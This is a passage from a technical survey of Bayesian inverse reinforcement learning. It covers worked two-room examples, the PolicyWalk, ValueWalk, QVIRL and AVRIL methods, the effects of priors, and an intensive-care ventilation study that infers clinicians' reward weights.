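Suppose the observer of the two rooms considers only two rewards, 1 for every step in B and 1 for every step in A, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. As before, γ = 0.5 and β = 1. Under the B-reward, the best achievable return is 2 from B and 1 from A, so

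Q⋆(A, go) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and Q⋆(A, stay) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The softmax rule then gives "go" a probability of 0.62. Under the A-reward, the two Q-values are 1.5 and 2, and the probability of "go" is 0.38.

In the five recorded visits to A, the expert chose "go" four times and "stay" once. The likelihood is 0.62⁴ × 0.38 = 0.057 for the B-reward and 0.38⁴ × 0.62 = 0.013 for the A-reward, a ratio of 4.48 before rounding. The posterior probability of the B-reward is therefore 4.48/5.48 = 0.82. With β = 5, the same five pairs would give more than 0.999, so the observer's confidence depends heavily on how reliable they assume the expert is.

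The sum over actions in the denominator is essential. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant and leave it out of their sampler. Taken literally, their formula would reverse the result. The Q-values of the five recorded pairs add up to 4.5 under the B-reward and 8 under the A-reward, so the data would favour the A-reward by a factor of 33, only because the observer watched the expert in A. Later versions of the method include the sum.

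Normalising separately in each state causes what Rawat and Rust call label bias. Suppose two actions lead to equally good states, one with a single path onwards and the other with two equally good paths. The single path has a probability of 0.5 and each of the other two has 0.25, although all three have the same return.

### Transition probabilities that cancel and those that don't

The dynamics appear in the likelihood in two places, and only one of them drops out. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, write the probability of a whole trajectory as

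Π_i π_r(a_i|s_i) × Π_i P(s_{i+1}|s_i, a_i),

where π_r is the softmax policy for reward r. The second product is the same for every reward, so it cancels when the observer compares rewards. This is why the original method can ignore the recorded next states. But π_r comes from Q⋆, and computing Q⋆ requires knowing where each action leads.

The two rooms show how much depends on this. The five pairs stay the same in every row of the table, and only the observer's belief about the door changes:

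| What the observer believes | Probability of "go" under the B-reward | Probability of "go" under the A-reward | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for the B-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door works | 0.62 | 0.38 | 4.48 | 0.82 |
| The door sticks one time in four | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.62 | 0.78 |
| The door is locked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Go" and "stay" have swapped effects | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

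An observer who believes the door is locked learns nothing, because neither reward gives the expert any reason to prefer one action. An observer who swaps the effects of the two actions draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. The original method is therefore model-based, even though its data are state-action pairs. It doesn't check the assumed dynamics against the record, because it doesn't use the next states. Ramachandran and Amir end their paper by asking how robust the learned reward would be if the expert and the learner faced different dynamics. Later variants infer the dynamics together with the reward, or work from recorded transitions alone.

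### PolicyWalk

With two candidate rewards, the observer can compute the posterior by hand. With a separate unknown reward for each of N states, there are far too many candidates to list. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward vectors a distance δ apart:

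1. Pick a random reward vector r and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's Q-function and switching to the actions with the highest values.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector r̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-function of π under r̃.
4. If some action now has a higher value than the one π takes, π is no longer optimal. Continue policy iteration from π to find the new optimal policy.
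5. Move to r̃ with probability min(1, p(r̃|D)/p(r|D)), and otherwise stay at r. Return to step 2.

Step 5 uses only a ratio of posteriors, so the unknown p(D) cancels. Suppose the walk can visit only the two rewards from the example and always proposes switching to the other. It accepts every move from the A-reward to the B-reward, but the reverse move only with probability 1/4.48 = 0.22. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends 82 per cent of its time at the B-reward, which is that reward's posterior probability.

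Keeping track of π saves a lot of work. For a fixed policy, the values solve the linear equations V^π = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ r, where P^π contains the transition probabilities under π. A small change in the reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and when the policy does change, a few rounds of policy iteration usually suffice. But the sampler still uses P^π at every step, and it may take many thousands of steps. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shortcut by Michini and How, who leave out states unlike those the expert visited.

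Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Dividing the rewards by N has the same effect on a Boltzmann expert as dividing β by N, so the theorem covers experts whose choices become almost random as N grows. If β rises with N to compensate, the bound grows exponentially. Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement is hardly a restriction, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy, but this rescaling doesn't remove the restriction on the expert.

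### Why the posterior mean is a good reward to plan with

To choose a single policy, the learner has to summarize the posterior over rewards. The policy loss is the best achievable return under the expert's reward minus the return of the learner's policy under that same reward. Ramachandran and Amir show that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss.

The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed policy and known dynamics, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards. The average return over the posterior therefore equals the return under the posterior mean reward. The best achievable return doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses, so minimising the expected loss means maximising this average return.

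In the example, the mean reward is 0.82 in B and 0.18 in A, so the optimal policy under the mean reward goes to B. Starting from A, this policy loses nothing if the expert has the B-reward and loses 1 otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.18. Staying in A has an expected loss of 0.82.

The theorem is stated for any norm of the losses from several starting states, but the argument works only for their sum. Suppose the two rewards are equally likely. The mean reward is then the same in both rooms, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that never moves. Under either reward, that policy loses 1 when it starts in one of the rooms, so its largest loss is always 1. A policy that heads for B loses nothing from either room under one reward and 1 from both under the other, so its expected largest loss is 0.5.

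### What common priors do

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior within a fixed range when nothing is known about the reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior peaked at zero suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards. For planning tasks with a few goal states, they propose a Beta prior that puts more probability near the two ends of the range.

Priors matter most when there are few data. For any reward that depends only on the room, let d be the reward in B minus the reward in A. Solving the Bellman equation shows that the expert's probability of going from A is 1/(1 + exp(−d/2)), and that of staying in B is the same. The five recorded pairs fit best at d = 2.77, where this probability is 0.8. The most probable reward under each prior is rather different:

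| Prior for the reward in each room | Difference d for the most probable reward |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | 2.77 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 2.71 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.93 |
| Laplacian, proportional to exp(−\|r\|) | 0 |

Under the Laplacian prior, the most probable difference between the rooms stays at 0 unless the evidence is strong. With four times as many pairs in the same proportions, it rises to 1.69.

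A prior can also describe how the rewards of different states are related. In an adventure game, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure, so states that differ only in such details should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir encoded this with an Ising prior, which recovered rewards better than uniform or Gaussian priors. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) warn that informative priors can bias the result or make it less sensitive to new demonstrations.

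### The single most probable reward

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argue for using the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the one with the highest posterior density, instead of the posterior mean, because the mean also averages over rewards that contradict the expert's behaviour.

Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, while the other returns to the first state. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 elsewhere, so an optimal expert always tries to move right. The data contain the optimal action for every state, and only the two end rewards are unknown. Even so, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward takes the return action in the first state, whereas the optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's.

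This happens even though Choi and Kim use Gaussian priors that peak at the true rewards. But they also restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, which moves the prior averages to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the prior hardly distinguishes the two ends of the chain. The example doesn't contradict the theorem about the mean. The expert made no mistakes here, whereas the theorem concerns the average loss over all the rewards the posterior allows, including those under which the expert's recorded actions were mistakes.

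The MAP reward also did better than the posterior mean in a simulated car race with 3,150 states. A fast driver reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average, a policy from the MAP reward in 24.8 and a policy from the posterior mean in 33.0. For a slow driver, both methods found the right policy. Choi and Kim find the MAP reward by following the gradient of the posterior, which takes far fewer iterations than sampling. Each new reward may still require solving the MDP, so they store every policy they find, along with the region of rewards for which it is optimal. Reusing these policies made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

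The MAP form connects several IRL methods. Choi and Kim replace the likelihood with exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the data, and show that different choices of f and the prior reproduce existing algorithms:

| Method | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories | The expert's return minus the best achievable return | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning | The same gap, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
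| MWAL, a method based on game theory | The optimal policy's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between the action probabilities of the expert and the learner | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | The log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy finds the MAP reward under a Laplacian prior. These results show which rewards each method ranks higher. However, most of these choices of f don't come from a model of how an expert picks actions, so the "posterior" is better read as a score than as a probability.

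A mean is not always available. Topper and colleagues infer rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for delivering coffee only after collecting it. They represent each reward as a small machine with a memory, and there is no known way to average two such machines. They instead search for the most probable machine with simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts worse candidates less often over time. In one grid world, the resulting policy earned 0.68 per episode, compared with 0.55 for the noisy expert. The search was easier because the size of the machine and the possible reward values were given in advance.

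### ValueWalk

PolicyWalk proposes a reward and then has to find its Q-function. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that instead proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them. It subtracts the discounted best value in the next state from each Q-value, as CSI does with classifier scores, but uses the known dynamics to average over next states.

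In the two rooms, suppose the sampler proposes Q-values of 1 for going from A, 0.5 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 1.5 for going from B. Subtracting half the best Q-value in the next room from each of these gives rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is the B-reward. This requires no planning. The sampler computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values and the prior probability from the rewards.

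The prior is a density over rewards, but the walk moves through Q-values, so the density needs a correction. The rewards are calculated from the Q-values as r = (I − γP̄)Q, where P̄ gives the probability of moving from each state-action pair to the next when the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. The prior density for Q is p(r) det(I − γP̄), where the determinant measures how much converting Q-values to rewards stretches or shrinks volumes. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made little difference in practice.

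They compared samplers on grid worlds of three sizes. Successive steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the table shows the seconds needed for each effective sample, the equivalent of one independent draw:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

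Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant candidates that are still plausible. ValueWalk also uses this method, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. With 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk, and sampling Q-values accounted for a factor of 24. On the smallest grid, there was no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk.

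ValueWalk reduces the computation, but this version still uses the transition probabilities P(s'|s, a). In the smallest grid, the shortest route to the goal crosses a cell with a reward of −30, and the expert always goes around it. Although the expert never entered this cell, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on rewards that are lower there than in the two cells below it. The sampler can infer this because the transition probabilities include the shorter route. A method without the dynamics lacks this evidence about cells missing from the demonstrations.

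Mandyam and colleagues avoid repeated planning differently, by assuming that the observer has demonstrations from earlier experts whose rewards are known. They estimate the probability of a pair (s, a) under a candidate reward from how often similar pairs occurred under similar rewards. They suggest that doctors' notes could supply the known rewards. Bajgar and colleagues object that the method fundamentally depends on access to the dynamics. This is true if the observer must create the training demonstrations by solving the MDP for many rewards. If suitable records already exist, the dynamics enter only through the earlier experts' behaviour.

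### Bayesian IRL in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies on these samplers. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next, and runs PolicyWalk or ValueWalk from scratch after each new one. It also reports that a faster method, which approximates the posterior, gave uncertainty estimates that were unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

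Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, consider records from several experts with different goals. They use a Dirichlet process prior to infer the number of different rewards from the data. Each likelihood calculation runs 100 rounds of the soft Bellman equation with known dynamics, so the original computational burden remains.

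On a grid of 100 cells, their sampler correctly sorted 20 trajectories into two groups, one from an expert who liked red objects and one from an expert who liked blue ones. This took 500 rounds, and after 300 it still found three or four groups. It inferred the rewards much less accurately. With all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the true and inferred weights were 1.355 apart on average, almost as far as two perpendicular vectors (1.41). Spreading the work over eight processors made the sampler 4.8 times faster but lowered the grouping score from 0.80 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

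*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a distribution from a convenient family to the posterior. The method, QVIRL, uses a Gaussian distribution over optimal Q-values and converts it into a distribution over rewards in the same way as ValueWalk. This conversion uses the best value in the next state, but the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL takes the maximum of two actions at a time and approximates each result by a Gaussian. It also models how the errors in different Q-values are related, because adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the likelihood unchanged.

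The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random grids with 64 cells and known dynamics, using five demonstrations of five steps for each grid. If a posterior is well calibrated, its 90 per cent intervals should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ValueWalk and 52 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier variational method that learns only one Q-function. Calibration alone is weak evidence of learning, because the researchers drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution, and intervals taken from that distribution without any demonstrations would also contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The policies based on the mean reward are better evidence. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible, they scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL.

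With a posterior, the learner can also plan cautiously by maximising its average return over the worst tenth of the rewards that the posterior allows, rather than over all of them. With ValueWalk, this raised the worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1, a gain smaller than the measurement uncertainty, and lowered the average over the posterior from 112.1 to 107.7. The optimal policy for the true reward had a worst-tenth score of only −4.1, because it crosses cells that the expert never visited, where the posterior allows for bad rewards.

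### Directions the data cannot inform

A posterior can show which explanations the data leave open. In the smallest ValueWalk grid, the reward at the goal might be positive, or it might be mildly negative if the rewards elsewhere are negative too. The expert could be seeking something good or escaping something bad, and a single estimate would show only one of them.

However, showing the ambiguity doesn't reduce it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a Boltzmann expert's behaviour divides rewards into classes whose members no amount of data can separate. Mandyam and colleagues prove that their method's posterior concentrates on the class containing the true reward, without singling out that reward. They say this is the first guarantee of its kind for Bayesian IRL. The likelihood is constant within a class, so only the prior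 distinguishes one reward from another. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, proves more generally that when the data only partly determine a statistical model, the posterior becomes, with enough data, the prior restricted to the values that fit.

For rewards that depend only on the room, the likelihood depends on the difference d between the two rewards but not on their average. If the two priors are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 10, the average is independent of d, and its standard deviation stays at 7.1 however many pairs the observer records. So the 90 per cent interval for the reward in B never gets narrower than about 23.

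A bounded prior can make the posterior look more informative than it is. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 and the data establish that d = 1, the posterior for the reward in B is uniform between 0 and 1. An observer who concludes from this that the expert likes being in B is relying on the bounds of the prior, because rewards of −5 in B and −6 in A would fit the behaviour equally well.

An experiment by Choi and Kim shows the same effect on a larger scale. They inferred 36 reward weights from 500 recorded pairs on a grid of 576 cells. Replacing a uniform prior with the Gaussian distribution that had generated the weights cut the error in the MAP weights from 4.45 to 0.83. The resulting policies were equally good in the original environment, with shortfalls in return of 0.13 and 0.16.

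The prior can matter a great deal in a new environment. Suppose the observer knows the noisy expert's probabilities exactly, and rewards may depend on the action as well as the room. Every reward that fits those probabilities is the log-policy reward shaped by the soft values V(A) and V(B), so only those two numbers are unknown. If someone locks the door, the log-odds of "go" in A become 1.39 − 0.5[V(B) − V(A)]. With independent Gaussian priors for the four rewards, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 90 per cent interval for the probability of "go" runs from 0.54 to 0.84. With a standard deviation of 10, it runs from 0.002 to more than 0.999. More recordings of the expert with the door working would not change either interval.

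## Bayesian IRL from recorded data alone

PolicyWalk uses the dynamics to compute the Q-values in the likelihood for each candidate reward. An observer with only recorded data could keep the sampler and run fitted Q-iteration on the recorded transitions for each reward it proposes, as one study of intensive care did. But a sampler may propose many thousands of rewards, so most methods for this setting avoid repeating the calculation.

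### One matrix for all rewards

Tossou and Dimitrakakis propose two models. Their reward-prior model places the prior on rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir did, and writes both the reward and the Q-function as weighted sums of features:

r(s, a) = w_R·φ_R(s, a) and Q(s, a) = w_Q·φ_Q(s, a).

Least-squares temporal differences on the expert's transitions then give the weights of Q directly from the weights of the reward:

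w_Q = A⁻¹Z w_R = C w_R, where

A = Σ_t φ_Q(s_t, a_t)[φ_Q(s_t, a_t) − γφ_Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]ᵀ and Z = Σ_t φ_Q(s_t, a_t)φ_R(s_t, a_t)ᵀ.

The next states enter only through A. For a Boltzmann expert, the log-likelihood of the record is

Σ_t [βφ_Q(s_t, a_t)·C w_R − log Σ_b exp(βφ_Q(s_t, b)·C w_R)].

This function of w_R is concave, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. The likelihood in PolicyWalk isn't guaranteed to be concave, because the maximum in the Bellman equation makes Q⋆ nonlinear in the reward.

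In the two rooms, suppose the reward depends only on the room and each state-action pair has its own Q-feature. A long record of the noisy expert gives this matrix C:

| Pair | Weight on the reward in A | Weight on the reward in B |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Stay in A | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Stay in B | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| Go from B | 0.58 | 1.42 |

Each row contains the discounted number of steps the expert spends in each room after taking that action. SCIRL's classifier uses the same numbers, so the main difference is that this method uses a softmax likelihood instead of SCIRL's margin.

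If the reward is d higher in B than in A, going from A is better than staying there by 0.53d, and staying in B is better than going by the same amount. In the long run, the noisy expert takes the better action eight times out of nine, so the likelihood is highest when 0.53d = log 8, which gives d = 3.95. The fitted expert takes the better action with probability 0.89 in both rooms, whereas the real one does so with probability 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B.

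The calculation values each action as if the expert will keep acting as before, mistakes included. For an expert who uses the ordinary Q⋆, the gap would be 0.50d instead of 0.53d. The two gaps are close because this expert makes few mistakes.

### A prior on Q-values

The policy-optimality model starts from an idea of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, who put a prior on policies and then considered every reward under which a policy is within ε of optimal. There are usually far too many such rewards to consider. Tossou and Dimitrakakis simplify the model by putting the prior on the Q-weights themselves, which leaves

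Σ_t [βφ_Q(s_t, a_t)·w_Q − log Σ_b exp(βφ_Q(s_t, b)·w_Q)].

This is the earlier log-likelihood with w_Q in place of C w_R, and it contains no next states. With the flat prior used in the experiments, it is also the objective of multinomial logistic regression, so the model amounts to behavioural cloning with a linear classifier.

Calling the classifier's scores Q-values adds no information. As with CSI, adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the fitted policy unchanged but changes any reward computed from the scores.

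The reward-prior model learns something more when the reward has fewer features than the Q-function. C then limits the fit to Q-functions that some permitted reward could produce, which is why the model could not match both of the noisy expert's probabilities. If the reward had a separate weight for every state-action pair in the two rooms, C would be invertible and the two models would fit the same policy.

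Both models return a single best estimate, so they don't show how uncertain that estimate is. Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried priors that favour sparse weights, but these made the objective harder to maximise and didn't improve results in preliminary tests.

### Blackjack, a grid and tic-tac-toe

The researchers compared the two models with methods that used the dynamics, including maximum entropy IRL, Abbeel and Ng's projection method, a Bayesian sampler, and Levine and colleagues' feature-building method, FIRL. They varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 10,000 and measured how far each learned policy's return fell below the best possible return.

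Blackjack had 201 states, defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player held an ace that could count as 11. The reward had 14 features, and the expert played optimally. Over 200 runs, the reward-prior model performed best, ahead of FIRL. The Bayesian sampler and two margin-based and game-theoretic methods performed far worse than the expert, even with 10,000 demonstrations. Both new models also needed much less computing time than the others.

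The second test used a 32 by 32 grid with 64 reward features, and moves failed with probability 0.3. The true reward was positive in two corner regions and negative elsewhere. Each demonstration lasted eight steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. With few demonstrations, the policy-optimality model did slightly better than every other method. With more data, the two models approached FIRL's performance but did not beat it.

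In tic-tac-toe, the expert chose at random among the moves that are best against a perfect opponent, and the demonstrations showed it playing against a random opponent. Both models quickly learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent. Against a random opponent, they won more games than the expert, while maximum entropy IRL matched the expert and FIRL failed completely.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute the wins over the expert to their models, which allow for a suboptimal expert and are designed to recover the true reward. That can't be the whole explanation, since the policy-optimality model never fits a reward. The features probably helped. In this game, φ_Q describes the board after the player's move, including how many lines contain two or three of the player's marks, so the rules of the game were partly built in. A classifier with these features can learn to prefer threatening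 moves even if the expert chose them no more often than other safe ones.

These are strong results for imitation from records alone but weaker evidence about rewards. A simple linear classifier performed about as well as methods given the dynamics, which suggests that copying the expert was enough to do well on these tasks.

### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to the aim of a distribution over rewards. Their method is called approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL). It trains two neural networks together on recorded transitions. One gives a mean m and a variance v for the reward of each pair, which define a Gaussian distribution q. The other gives Q-values. For each recorded state, action, next state and next action, the method maximises

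log π_Q(a|s) − KL(q(r(s, a)) ‖ p(r(s, a))) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a')).

Here π_Q is the softmax policy, p is the prior, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far q is from p. Training on the first term alone would be behavioural cloning. The last term links the networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be likely under q. Computing this term requires only the recorded next state and action, so AVRIL is model-free and can run without an environment.

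Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that using a single Q-network is theoretically suspect, because a Q-function corresponds to one reward and the posterior covers many, but training a separate network for every sampled reward would take far too long. They also show that, with a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the middle term penalises the square of the implied reward. AVRIL is therefore biased towards small rewards among those that fit, much as IQ-Learn is.

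The main test used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, with one step per day. The task was to predict whether clinicians would ventilate a patient and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision in both versions, but the margins were small. For ventilation, the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was between 0.904 and 0.920 for every method, including cloning.

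The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of patient measurements, blood pressure had the largest weight. A policy trained offline on the learned reward matched clinicians slightly less well than AVRIL's own Q-network did.

### The width of AVRIL's posterior

With a separate mean and variance for each pair, a short calculation shows what determines AVRIL's uncertainty. Take a pair whose implied reward is zero every time it appears, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The best mean is then zero, and each record contributes

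½(1 − λ) log v − ½v

plus a constant. For λ below 1, this is largest at v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the variance is 0.5 whether the pair appears ten times or ten thousand times, because every record adds another copy of the same expression. When λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. A true posterior becomes narrower as evidence accumulates, at least in the directions that the data can inform.

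Experimental results fit this calculation. Chan and van der Schaar plotted the standard deviation of AVRIL's reward on a small grid and found that it was low where the expert had been and high elsewhere. The map shows which states lack data, but its values depend heavily on λ. In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL's posterior falls back to the prior when λ is too low and collapses towards a single value when it is too high. Even with the best λ, chosen on ten separate grids, AVRIL's distance from the reference posterior was 1.70, compared with 0.49 for QVIRL.

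As a result, in the earlier ValueWalk experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, AVRIL's posterior on the nine-cell grid gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the dangerous cell. Because the expert never visited the dangerous cell, the posterior also left its reward about as high as that of most other cells. A version of AVRIL with access to the dynamics corrected the second error.

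*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL's objective to language models. It points out another complication: the reward, which is fixed in ordinary Q-learning, keeps changing while the Q-network learns from it.

### ValueWalk and QVIRL without the dynamics

ValueWalk and QVIRL both keep track of many possible Q-functions, which AVRIL does not. Each has a version for recorded data that replaces the average over next states with the one next state on record:

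r(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γ max_a' Q(s', a').

This is CSI's formula with Q-values in place of classifier scores. It is exact in a deterministic environment, but in a stochastic one the method needs many similar transitions to average out the differences. Bajgar and colleagues also describe a more fully Bayesian alternative that samples the transition probabilities along with the Q-values. This alternative represents uncertainty about both the environment and the reward, but it is model-based.

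On three simulated control tasks, the recorded-data version of ValueWalk reached nearly expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. With very little data, AVRIL could be very overconfident. On Lunar Lander, it initially gave the expert's actual choices an average log-probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000, although there were only four actions. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

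QVIRL is a faster way to keep uncertainty about Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on two Atari games with images of the screen as input and 20 demonstrations per game:

| Method | Score, Pong | Score, Space Invaders | Log-likelihood of new expert actions, Pong | Log-likelihood of new expert actions, Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.8 | −18.7 |
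| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.4 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.8 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.1 | −5.2 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted the expert's actions much better. Part of this advantage comes from QVIRL averaging its predictions over many possible Q-values, which avoids extreme probabilities, while the other methods based their predictions on a single set of scores.

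The calibration results are less secure in this setting. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals were accurate on grids with known dynamics, where Bayes' theorem fixes the balance between prior and likelihood. The version for continuous states trains on small batches of transitions, and the user must set the prior's weight, again called λ. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other policies, because the posterior is trained only where there is data. These transitions may come from the learner's own trials, which a hospital could not allow, or from old records of non-experts.

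*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also infers a distribution over rewards from demonstrations, but it allows the same action in the same state to earn different rewards. A wide distribution therefore means that the expert's rewards vary, which more data would not change, whereas a wide Bayesian posterior means that the observer knows too little about the reward.

### Learning the likelihood from earlier experts

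The kernel-density method of Mandyam and colleagues avoids planning by using demonstrations from earlier experts whose rewards are known. Each training example is a triple (s_j, a_j, r_j), where r_j is a whole reward function. The likelihood of a pair under a candidate reward r is

p̂(s, a|r) = Σ_j K((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) K'(r, r_j) / Σ_j K'(r, r_j).

The kernels K and K' are large when their two arguments are similar and close to zero when they are very different.

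Suppose "stay in B" makes up half the recorded pairs from experts who liked room B and a fifth of those from experts who liked room A. If both groups have equally many records and the kernel K counts only identical pairs, a reward halfway between the two groups' rewards gives this pair a likelihood of 0.35, the average of the two fractions.

The formula estimates the probability of a state and an action together, whereas other Bayesian methods use the probability of the action given the state. How often the expert visits each state is useful evidence because it reflects where the expert's actions lead, but it can also mislead. If a new expert simply started in room B more often than the earlier ones, the inferred reward would tend to favor B.

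The number of training rewards also limits what the method can learn. With Gaussian kernels and ordinary distances, as in the experiments, the likelihood depends on a candidate reward only through how much closer it is to one training reward than to another. With n different training rewards, the data can therefore constrain at most n − 1 independent combinations of the reward's parameters, and the prior determines the rest.

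This makes one result puzzling. On a grid of four cells, the true reward was 1 in the last cell and 0 elsewhere. One training reward was 1 in the first cell, and the other was 1 in the second. Mandyam and colleagues report a posterior concentrated near the true reward. Under their formula, however, these training rewards can inform only the difference between the first two cells, so any concentration in the other two must have another source. On a grid of 25 cells with three training rewards, the posterior mean correctly favoured the goal but was wrong in some other cells, as the limit would suggest.

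The larger test, a simulation of sepsis treatment, avoids this problem. A neural network compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features, so the reward had three weights, and there were four training rewards. In four versions of the task, policies based on the method's posterior lost less return than those based on AVRIL when the new expert supplied fewer than 1,000 pairs. Giving AVRIL a prior calculated from the training rewards didn't eliminate this difference and made its results erratic.

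The comparison shows that known rewards from related tasks can be very useful. But the researchers built the true reward from the same three features that the method used, and they trained the compression network on random samples from the simulator. Real clinicians' objectives may not fit three such features, and Mandyam and colleagues expect the likelihood to be less accurate if the earlier experts were not optimal for their stated rewards.

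### Ventilation and sedation in intensive care

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied Bayesian IRL to data from real patients. They wanted to know how clinicians balance taking a patient off a ventilator, keeping vital signs stable and choosing a sedative dose. They first tried Abbeel and Ng's approach, which failed to converge. They attributed this to features that depended on how long patients stayed and how often doctors put them back on the ventilator.

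The data came from MIMIC-III. The researchers excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or were not successfully discharged from hospital, then selected 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. They used 566 admissions for training and 141 for testing, and filled in missing measurements to get one state every ten minutes. Each state had 13 features, including heart rate, age and whether the patient was on the ventilator. The eight actions combined ventilator on or off with four levels of sedation.

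The sampler was PolicyWalk, with fitted Q-iteration in place of exact planning. In each round, boosted decision trees learned Q-values from 10,000 recorded transitions. The reward had seven components based on hospital guidelines, and the sampler searched for their weights, each between 0 and 1. The study reports one set of weights and no measure of uncertainty:

| Component of the reward | Sign in the published formula | Inferred weight |
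|---|---|---|
| Vital signs within a normal range | + | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | − | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | + | 0.18 |
| Remaining off the ventilator | + | 0.12 |
| Off the ventilator with breathing measures outside the limits | − | 0.08 |
| Remaining on the ventilator | + | 0.28 |
| Going onto the ventilator | − | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that clinicians care most about stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator. Their formula doesn't support the second conclusion, because it adds the term for remaining on the ventilator rather than subtracting it. Taken literally, it rewards keeping patients on the ventilator and gives that term the largest weight. This may be a misprint.

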